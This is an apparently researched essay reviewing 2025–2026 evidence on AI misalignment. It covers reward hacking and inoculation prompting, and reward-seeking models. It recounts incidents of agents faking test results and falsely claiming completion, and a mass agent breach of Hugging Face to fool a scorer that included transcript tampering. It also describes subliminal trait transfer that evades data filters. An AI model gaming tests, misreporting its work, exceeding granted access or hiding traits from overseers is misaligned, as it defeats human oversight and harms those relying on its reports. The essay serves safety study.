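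### Permission to cheat

The most obvious remedy is to stop models from cheating in training, but closing every loophole is difficult. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead tried inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%.

We would expect this if the harm comes from an association between cheating and malice, because a model that exploits a loophole with its developers' permission is following instructions rather than cheating. Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

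Jose and Stastny found that inoculation worked even better in their version. Their inoculated models cheated but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but their models had so little misalignment to reduce, and their margins of error were so wide, that their result is only weak evidence against the others.

Inoculation limits how far the problem spreads, but the company still ends up with a model that cheats whenever cheating is rewarded. An agent that fakes its test results with permission may be less dangerous in other respects, but the company still can't use those results.

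Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could inoculate a model before it learned to cheat. They trained Llama on about 56,000 made-up documents that described cheating as a helpful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. The model seemed to accept this. It defended the idea under pressure and approved of its own cheating when asked to judge it. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than cheating models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

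The documents failed to break the existing link between cheating and misalignment, and Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened it. But similar documents could create a new link. When documents described models that cheat as judging actions by their consequences, Llama reasoned about ethics that way after learning to cheat. This supports the idea that associations determine what a model learns from cheating. It also means that developers cannot rely on a model's stated views to predict how later training will change it.

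In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the test questions and found a further problem with most of these remedies. Models that seemed well behaved sometimes became misaligned again when part of a question resembled their training. The cue could be as minor as an instruction to format the answer like a computer program.

| Model | What it learned from | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
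|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chats | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | Near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code that users wanted for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The first row gives the original result by Betley and colleagues, and the others come from Dubiński and colleagues. Mixing in a few ordinary conversations almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but a quarter of the answers were still misaligned when the cue was present. Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards worked much better, though not perfectly. In the last row, code that users had asked for did some harm to GPT-4.1 but almost none to GPT-4o, which qualifies one of the original control experiments.

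Inoculation can leave a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that happened to match Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model sometimes claimed to be Hitler. They then added a training prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. This nearly eliminated the claims when the prompt was absent, but the model claimed to be Hitler almost every time the prompt was present. Some versions also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a different form of inoculation, in which negating the original prompt often still brought back bad behaviour.

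*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the internal activity that different prompts cause in a model. A prompt tends to revive the suppressed behaviour more strongly when the activity it causes is closer to that caused by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than the wording did. But measuring it requires knowing the inoculation prompt, so it would not help much with a flaw in training that nobody has noticed.

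Inoculation may work better in Anthropic's training than in these experiments, because Anthropic's models learn from their own attempts and write out their reasoning, while most of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained imitated finished answers from elsewhere. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, the inoculation prompt later led it to give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if the training examples came from another model, but 11.6% if they came from GPT-4.1 itself. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much misalignment remains in Claude.

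MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that training the model on human preferences about its answers, the standard method of making a model safe, worked only partly. The misalignment disappeared in ordinary conversation, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. A company that judged such a model mainly by talking to it would think it had solved the problem, and would then use the model for the agentic tasks where the problem remained.

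### Does reward become the goal?

A model that cheats might have learned only some specific tricks, or it might have learned more generally to do whatever its grader (the process that scores its answers) seems to reward. A model of the second kind is called a reward-seeker. It would be hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, and it has good reason to expect this during an alignment test.

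Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned, reward-seeking model for *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026). Standard alignment evaluations reportedly failed to distinguish it from Anthropic's production models. This suggests that a good result on such evaluations is weak evidence of alignment, though the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model, because the researchers set out to make one. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release checks didn't reveal how severe the misalignment behind its cybersecurity incidents was.

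Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes the best-known argument against expecting training to produce reward-seekers. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the reward only determines how much the weights change. It strengthens whatever led the model to act as it did, which may not involve wanting reward. Similarly, a person may eat more pizza because it tastes good without caring about the brain signal that makes it taste good.

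Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. By this standard, a model that writes the expected answers directly into its program is just solving the task in an unintended way. He points to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude could have changed its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also disputes that training a system to maximise reward will, by definition, produce a system that tries to maximise reward.

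The formula does support Turner on that last point. The CoinRun agent received reward only for coins, and it learned to run to the right. But the formula does not rule out reward-seeking. If a model already reasons about what its grader will reward, and this helps it score well, training will strengthen that reasoning like anything else that works. Turner has acknowledged that he did not consider this in 2022. He was thinking of agents that start training with no idea of reward, whereas a language model has already read about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a true reward optimiser.

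Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, devised a test of part of this. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of a version on made-up documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents in which those preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

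The early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. As training went on, the model also followed the grader more on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in a program, though this varied between tests.

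A simple habit of finishing tasks does not easily explain these results. Such a habit should not almost disappear because the model has learned something new about its grader, especially when its developers supposedly want it to finish the task. So the late version's behaviour seems to have depended on what the grader would reward.

This experiment does not refute Turner's stricter claim, however. The model never had to choose between reward and doing what the grader asked for, and it did not tamper with its reward. Højmark and colleagues also cannot tell whether the grader's approval is a model's final goal or a means to another goal. They tested versions without safety training, and o3 is now an old model. Their results apply mainly to coding, where models have had a lot of practice satisfying automatic tests.

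Still, the disagreement seems to matter less for oversight than it first appears. People who delegate research need to know whether an agent will do good work when it thinks nobody is checking. An agent whose behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader may not, even if it would never try to seize control of its own reward.

Learning to cheat appears to make this dependence worse. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original model shifted its behaviour towards the grader's wishes by 33 percentage points, while the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

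### Steady aims and scattered mistakes

So far we have assumed that a model's failures follow a pattern. They might instead be mostly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the average result is from the right one. Variance measures how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and an agent always fails two of them. If it fails the same two every time, its average error per test is 0.2, and all of it is bias. If it fails a random two each time, the error is still 0.2, but bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0% in the first case and 80% in the second.

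The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This was partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

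Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as incoherent or more so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems may cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

This conclusion goes further than the experiments support. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives were not meaningfully flawed. They divide bias into how far the model's average behaviour departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people want, which correspond roughly to inner and outer alignment. The argument about proxies concerns the second part, which their tasks mostly leave out. They worry that this part would dominate if objectives were poor and models became more capable.

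Error-incoherence is also only the share of error that comes from variance. If better models reduce both bias and variance but reduce bias faster, their remaining mistakes will be fewer but more random. Combining several attempts can make errors less random, because averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth but does not change the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this effect in an experiment with o4-mini. They note that combining attempts is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because such agents can't undo their actions.

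A company can often repeat research done on a computer, though, and the views predict different results. Suppose an agent spends a week testing whether a new filter for training data improves a model, and the company runs the project ten times. If Hägele and colleagues are right, the longer the project, the more the agents' mistakes will differ. Some reports will make the filter look too good and others too bad. Comparing them would reveal that something is wrong, but this does not help if an agent has already deleted the data.

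If Turner is right, the agents will repeat whatever worked in training. They might write the expected result into a program wherever the project resembles a coding test with a loophole. The same mistake might appear in ten out of ten runs. But these mistakes would be habits, so an agent probably would not invent a new way of deceiving its reviewers to protect its score.

A reward-seeker would do its best work on whatever it expected someone to check. It might write an excellent final report with correct summary statistics but skip a tedious comparison that no reviewer would ask about. Ten runs might all have this gap. If the company announced that it would check the comparison, that work would improve, but the agents might cut corners elsewhere.

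Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI system that wants a high reward for its current task. Ten such agents would each care about their own score rather than a shared goal, so they would have little reason to work together for months to escape control. An agent with a lasting goal of its own would be more dangerous. It might do careful work for a long time and bias only the results that affect its goal, such as a test that decides whether the company will retrain it. None of these experiments shows that ordinary training has produced such an agent.

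## What have AI agents done in real coding and research work?

AI agents whose developers were not trying to make them misbehave have cheated on coding tests and claimed to have finished work they had not done. In July 2026, hundreds of them broke into another company's systems to try to pass a test. The agents mostly seem to have been trying to get a good result on their assigned task. Many continued even though they recognised that they were breaking the rules.

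### Cheating on coding tasks

METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

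METR had reported similar behaviour a year earlier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites METR's finding that reward hacking became increasingly evident in early and mid-2025. Asking a model to avoid reward hacking does not reliably help. In one comparison that MIRI lists, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the task's designer likely intended, though the increase may be due to chance. METR thinks that the prompt and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so any cheating rate applies only to the set-up in which it was measured.

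METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents overstepped their tasks, deceived their users, or both, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent faked a screenshot of a web app as proof that it had finished the job. Another accidentally saw the correct answer, then widened its confidence interval so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

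The second example is especially worrying for research because the result was right and only the stated uncertainty was false. A reviewer who checked the result would have found nothing wrong.

But we can learn little from 44 incidents about how often such things happen, because nobody has published how many transcripts METR's cases came from. Agents on Anthropic's main internal platform alone probably produce tens of millions of transcripts a week. A more useful figure is the 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks that involved cheating, though it excludes failed attempts to cheat and does not apply to easier work.

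### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating also makes it harder to tell what a model can do. METR gives each model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. From the results it estimates the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It does this by fitting a curve of roughly the form

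P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that would take a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depends almost entirely on what METR does with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
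| Leave those runs out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate the model, which might have completed some of these tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success overestimates it. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

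The gap between 11 and 270 hours looks enormous partly because the horizon is an extrapolation. If β is 1, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon completes 59% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 270-hour horizon completes 97%. The second model does well on almost everything in the test, so its curve falls to 50% only at lengths far beyond the longest task.

METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI R&D. This is a problem for any plan to restrict AI systems once their capabilities reach a set limit, because the more a model cheats, the less its developers know about how close it is to that limit.

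### Tasks that nobody can complete

Agents seem to cheat more as tasks get harder. In the extreme case, the task is impossible and the honest response is to report failure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI for impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples.

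One figure counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports. An agent can do either without the other, so these figures don't show that Claude is the less honest model. A programmer would much rather have an agent that hard-codes the expected answers and admits it than one that does nothing and claims success.

Most coding tasks are possible, so the rates in ordinary work should be much lower. They can still matter to someone who sees only the passing results. Suppose that 10% of a company's tasks are impossible, and that its agents complete half of the others honestly and successfully fake 45% of the impossible ones. Out of 100 tasks, the agents complete 45 honestly and fake 4.5, so one passing result in eleven is fake. If 35% of the tasks are impossible, the share rises to about a third.

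Research probably contains more impossible tasks than ordinary programming does. If a new way of filtering data does not improve a model, an agent told to find an improvement has an impossible task, but nobody knows this when they assign it because the experiment is meant to find out. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also mention that current models oversell incomplete work and write convincing but false proofs. They note that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but expect this to get harder as the tasks become harder to check.

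### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can break into software. Each agent received a target program and a description of one weakness in it. The instructions required the agent to use that weakness, and no other method, to obtain a piece of secret data, called the flag, as proof that it had broken in. But the benchmark's creators estimate that the specified weakness is not enough to break into 30–40% of the targets, so many agents could not succeed by following the rules.

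The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that the models ran with reduced safeguards. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the internal model to demonstrate bad behaviour.

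OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But many of those with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, noticed other agents using the same internal software repository, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted it for full marks. However, they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had got the flag in the wrong way. Almost everything they did from then on was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

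Hundreds of agents worked on ways to make a forged success look genuine. One of them coordinated the work by sending out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided further. Some agents tried to find out how the scorer worked from data at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained unauthorised access to its systems on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined in. They reached private records and code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped running by then, all at about the same time, and METR could not determine why.

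The agents wanted a general way to fool the scorer, but METR saw no sign that they had found one by 13 July.

### Why the agents joined in

METR looked at what the agents wrote in their chains of thought before they acted. It took 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and had AI agents label the reasons each one gave. Most had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
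|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

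Two thirds of the agents also sought credentials or infrastructure, not necessarily for a specific use. This fits Bostrom's thesis about instrumental goals, since OpenAI had asked these agents only to pass a test.

In the transcripts METR read, the agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, and METR found none that had concluded it was allowed. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts an earlier report by Fortune (2026), published in late July, that the AI did not know it was hacking. Fortune also reported that the AI was just completing a task, which seems right, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

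A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and took no part. Another could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, though it kept using its stolen access. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it considered this social engineering, and the other agent accepted the veto. Such restraint rarely made much difference, though. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some thought it was not their job, while others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

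The cooperation is harder to explain, because a classic reward-seeker would have little reason to help others cheat. Yet agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would tell the others something useful. Many of them thought their score was already lost because they had seen the flag too early, so they gave up little by volunteering. But at least one agreed even though it still had a large budget left. One OpenAI researcher's more mundane explanation was that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations. If so, they may have carried a useful habit into a situation where nobody wanted it, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the right. METR did not investigate this possibility.

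### Faults and persistence

Several ordinary faults made the incident possible. The repository's designers had not built it to stop users from communicating with each other, and a large share of the tasks did not work as intended. The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Otherwise, they might have submitted their forged flags and stopped.

These faults explain how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why they kept trying. Agents had already gained administrator access to the same repository on 26 June. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July, which led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI paused some evaluations, dealt with the weakness and moved to a fresh copy of the repository, which OpenAI says erased all the agents' earlier messages. New experiments started on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours the new agents were again leaving each other messages.

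Unlike an ordinary software bug, the problem persisted after a fix. OpenAI closed one gap and the agents found another, because they still had tasks they could not complete and kept looking for ways around them. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

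None of this requires the agents to have had a lasting goal of their own. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one people get. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways of doing so. The reader is probably right, but the argument about instrumental goals applies to just that kind of agent.

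It is less clear whether agents doing other work would behave the same way. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, so breaking into software outside the test was a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent cleaning data. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and it let some agents run for days. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards in the company's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. This is less reassuring for AI R&D than for customers, because companies routinely test new models with some safeguards turned off to find out what the models can do.

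The problem extends beyond OpenAI and beyond one unusual model. METR mentions reports of incidents in which other companies' agents improvised similar message boards. Anthropic's models had been misbehaving in evaluations since April, but the company didn't notice until July.

### When agents investigate agents

The investigators also delegated most of their own research to AI. The three of them had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. At the reading speed Lermen assumes, one person would need about two weeks to read a single transcript of two million tokens. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000, and checked what they could.

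The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found, but that people could not have done the job in six days without AI.

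During the attack, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as a harmless one. The agent that summarised this episode for the investigators failed to make clear that this behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators asked another agent to review the case, it suggested that the first summary may have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

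METR saw no evidence that either reviewer was lying, but noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. A second opinion from the same model therefore made the account less accurate, which is the concern if AI reviewers share the blind spots of the agents they review. This is a single case, and METR found that different instructions helped somewhat. But the people involved were experts looking for deception and had more time for each question than someone who reviews agents' work every day.

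The investigation's findings may also be unreliable, because METR used AI agents in its analysis and could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. The table of motives is based on labels by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% managed to make the record of an action differ from what they had done. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test. The agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated scorer rather than people, but a false record also misleads any person who reads it.

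### Anecdotes and denominators

In some of the messages, the agents gave themselves names, responded to the discovery of the board with "OH MY GOD!", and asked each other to accept "permadeath" for the good of the group. These messages are weak evidence that the agents were excited, loyal or brave, because language models learn to write from people, and people who work together on a risky project write like this. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, warns against reading intentions into such anecdotes. The investigators also had AI agents help pick out the most striking passages, and they worry that the selection may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents they were studying were.

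The agents' actions are better evidence of whether they had an aim than how they talked about those actions. They pursued the same result for days, changed methods when one failed, and dropped lines of work that did not help them. This is enough to say they had an aim, at least for the length of a task, by the definition at the start of the argument.

It is harder to say how common this is. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the least that "tens of thousands" can mean, at most 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that were already active on the message board when the attack got going, more than 90% quickly joined. These figures suggest very different levels of danger. The second is probably better evidence of what an agent does when the opportunity arises, but the agents didn't decide independently. They read the same messages and followed each other's lead, so the attack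 might be better thought of as one event that spread. If OpenAI ran the same experiment again, there might be no attack, or a larger one.

Cheating was more common than the attack. The part of the repository that the agents used for messages also contained almost 19 million other entries. From a random sample, METR estimates that more than 90% of these were related to cheating on hacking tasks and that less than 5% came from normal use of the repository.

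Published cases are more dramatic than typical ones, so they can make agents look worse than they are. But companies also influence what outsiders see. The four companies in METR's risk assessment could redact information about themselves or withdraw without an announcement, and METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the Hugging Face incident, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover such questions, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would address the cause. Without answers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the attack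 came from one unusually persistent research model or from something that many companies' training has in common.

A lower rate of cheating would not necessarily be reassuring either. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed incidents in its internal use of the model, including attempts to tell another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and had told METR about them. METR reasons that a company that catches these incidents would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that distinguishing a model that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to hide it requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally get before a release.

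## Can misalignment pass from one AI system to its successor?

One AI model can pass a trait to another through training data, sometimes even when people and other AI systems find nothing wrong with the data. AI agents already help train and test the models that will replace them. But even Pistillo and colleagues, who warn about this danger, cite no case in which agents doing ordinary AI R&D made the next model misaligned. A more immediate worry may be that honest agents will help convince a company that a misaligned successor is safe.

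### Five routes and a cycle

An agent can influence its successor through training data, rewards, code, evaluations and advice. A careless data filter can make the next model worse at reporting its own mistakes, and an AI judge that gives higher rewards to confident answers teaches the model to sound confident. A bug might cause the training program to skip part of the safety training without producing an error message. Evaluations don't change the successor, but they determine what people know about it, so an agent can make a flawed model look fine by writing easy test scenarios or leaving a bad result out of its summary.

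An AI system can affect its successors most widely through the advice it gives. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an agent that steers a company towards model designs that are especially hard to monitor, or approves safety experiments that waste resources. Such an agent would affect every later model without changing any model's data or code.

The "misalignment cycle" combines these routes. It starts when a company mistakes a misaligned agent for an aligned one and puts it to work on AI R&D. The agent influences training so that the next model shares its misalignment or contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. It also sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed the problem. The company then deploys the new, more capable model, which does the same to its own successor.

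The evidence for the steps in this cycle varies a lot:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents act against their developers' intentions | Real incidents in 2026 |
| Agents prepare data, rewards and tests for new models | Current practice at leading companies |
| An agent weakens research meant to detect misalignment | An experiment with a model that had learned to cheat |
| A model passes a trait to another through data | Experiments, mostly with traits that researchers chose |
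| A company deploys a misaligned successor because agents spoiled its tests | Hypothesis |
| Misalignment persists or grows over several generations | Hypothesis |

Pistillo and colleagues also mention that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and cite an OpenAI report on covert underperformance in safety research. These incidents make the cycle more plausible, but they come from different models in different situations. The cycle requires every step to happen in order, within one line of models, without anyone interrupting.

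Anthropic has warned that misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". Whether it does depends on how much of it each generation passes on. Suppose a system has m faults, its successor picks up a share q of them, and every new training run adds a faults of its own. The successor then has

qm + a

faults. If q is below 1, the number eventually settles at a/(1 − q). With ten new faults per generation and half of the old ones passed on, it settles at 20. If 90% pass on, it settles at 100. The number grows without limit only if q is 1 or more, which means that successors inherit at least as many faults as their predecessors had.

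The value of q is hard to estimate for real models. Companies retrain and test each new model, which should keep q low. Even if the number of faults stayed stable, they could become more dangerous as the models became more capable. Some faults also raise q. For example, a model that inherits a tendency to overlook mistakes in training data will let more of the other faults through when it prepares the data for the next model.

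### Traits hidden in numbers

One surprising piece of evidence for transfer comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), by Nief, Fu and colleagues, describes how the experiment works. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. The student sometimes answers with something like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

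Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

The effect apparently requires the teacher and the student to share a base model, meaning that both start from the same weights. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell to almost nothing when a Qwen student learned from numbers written by GPT-4o. One explanation is that a network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a change that makes certain numbers more likely may also make the word "cat" more likely. These accidental connections differ between models, but a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher shares them.

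This condition limits the danger for AI R&D but does not remove it. A successor trained from scratch has new weights, so hidden signals of this kind should not work on it. But companies also build several versions of a model on the same base, and one version might write training data for another.

Nief and colleagues think that even this overstates the problem. They trained their students with LoRA, a cheap method that Cloud and colleagues also used for their open models. It leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a small correction:

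W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, though the exact ranks varied by animal, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly.

The effect also depended on context. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when given the standard opening instruction from training. Without any opening instruction, it did so in about 13%, compared with 9% for the original model. A company that trains all of its successor model's weights, rather than using LoRA, may never see this effect. However, OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT results were also an artifact of LoRA.

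Draganov and colleagues modified the method to work across different models. They told a teacher model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, to write with a positive attitude towards the United Kingdom and to be brief. The teacher then answered ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. The researchers removed every answer that matched a list of about 100 telltale patterns, then had an AI judge check the rest three times for any hint of the attitude. The remaining answers just looked short, but the student models trained on them, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, came to favour the United Kingdom.

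The effect varied widely between models. After training on answers from a teacher model with a preference for Ronald Reagan, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named him as its favourite in 96% of tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in 74%, and the newer Gemma-4-12B in only 6%. Control models trained on answers from a neutral teacher never named him.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the transfer. In one, they told an AI filter exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. In another, a different model reworded every answer. Testing the finished student model sometimes revealed the problem, but this worked less well when the attitude appeared only in response to a password. A company that inspects its training data but not the resulting model could therefore miss this kind of transfer.

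But this was a deliberate attack, and in the main experiments every training example came from the biased teacher. The effect depended on the share of such examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few biased answers in a very large training set might therefore have little effect. The risk is greater where AI systems write most of the data, as they may in some stages of post-training.

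Bad behavior can spread between models without a hidden channel. Khalifa and Khan found that models learned to cheat from a tiny share of another model's solutions. Someone could have found the cheating by reading enough of those solutions.

### Honest researchers, wrong conclusion

AI agents could also help make their successors safer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered this in a 2025 essay, *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, one of several works that inspired the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine. In this plan, today's agents research how to align the next model, which then helps align the one after it. Each model is only slightly more capable than the last, so its predecessor should be able to do the research needed to align it. Because agents work quickly and cheaply, this may be the only way for alignment research to keep up with the rest of AI R&D.

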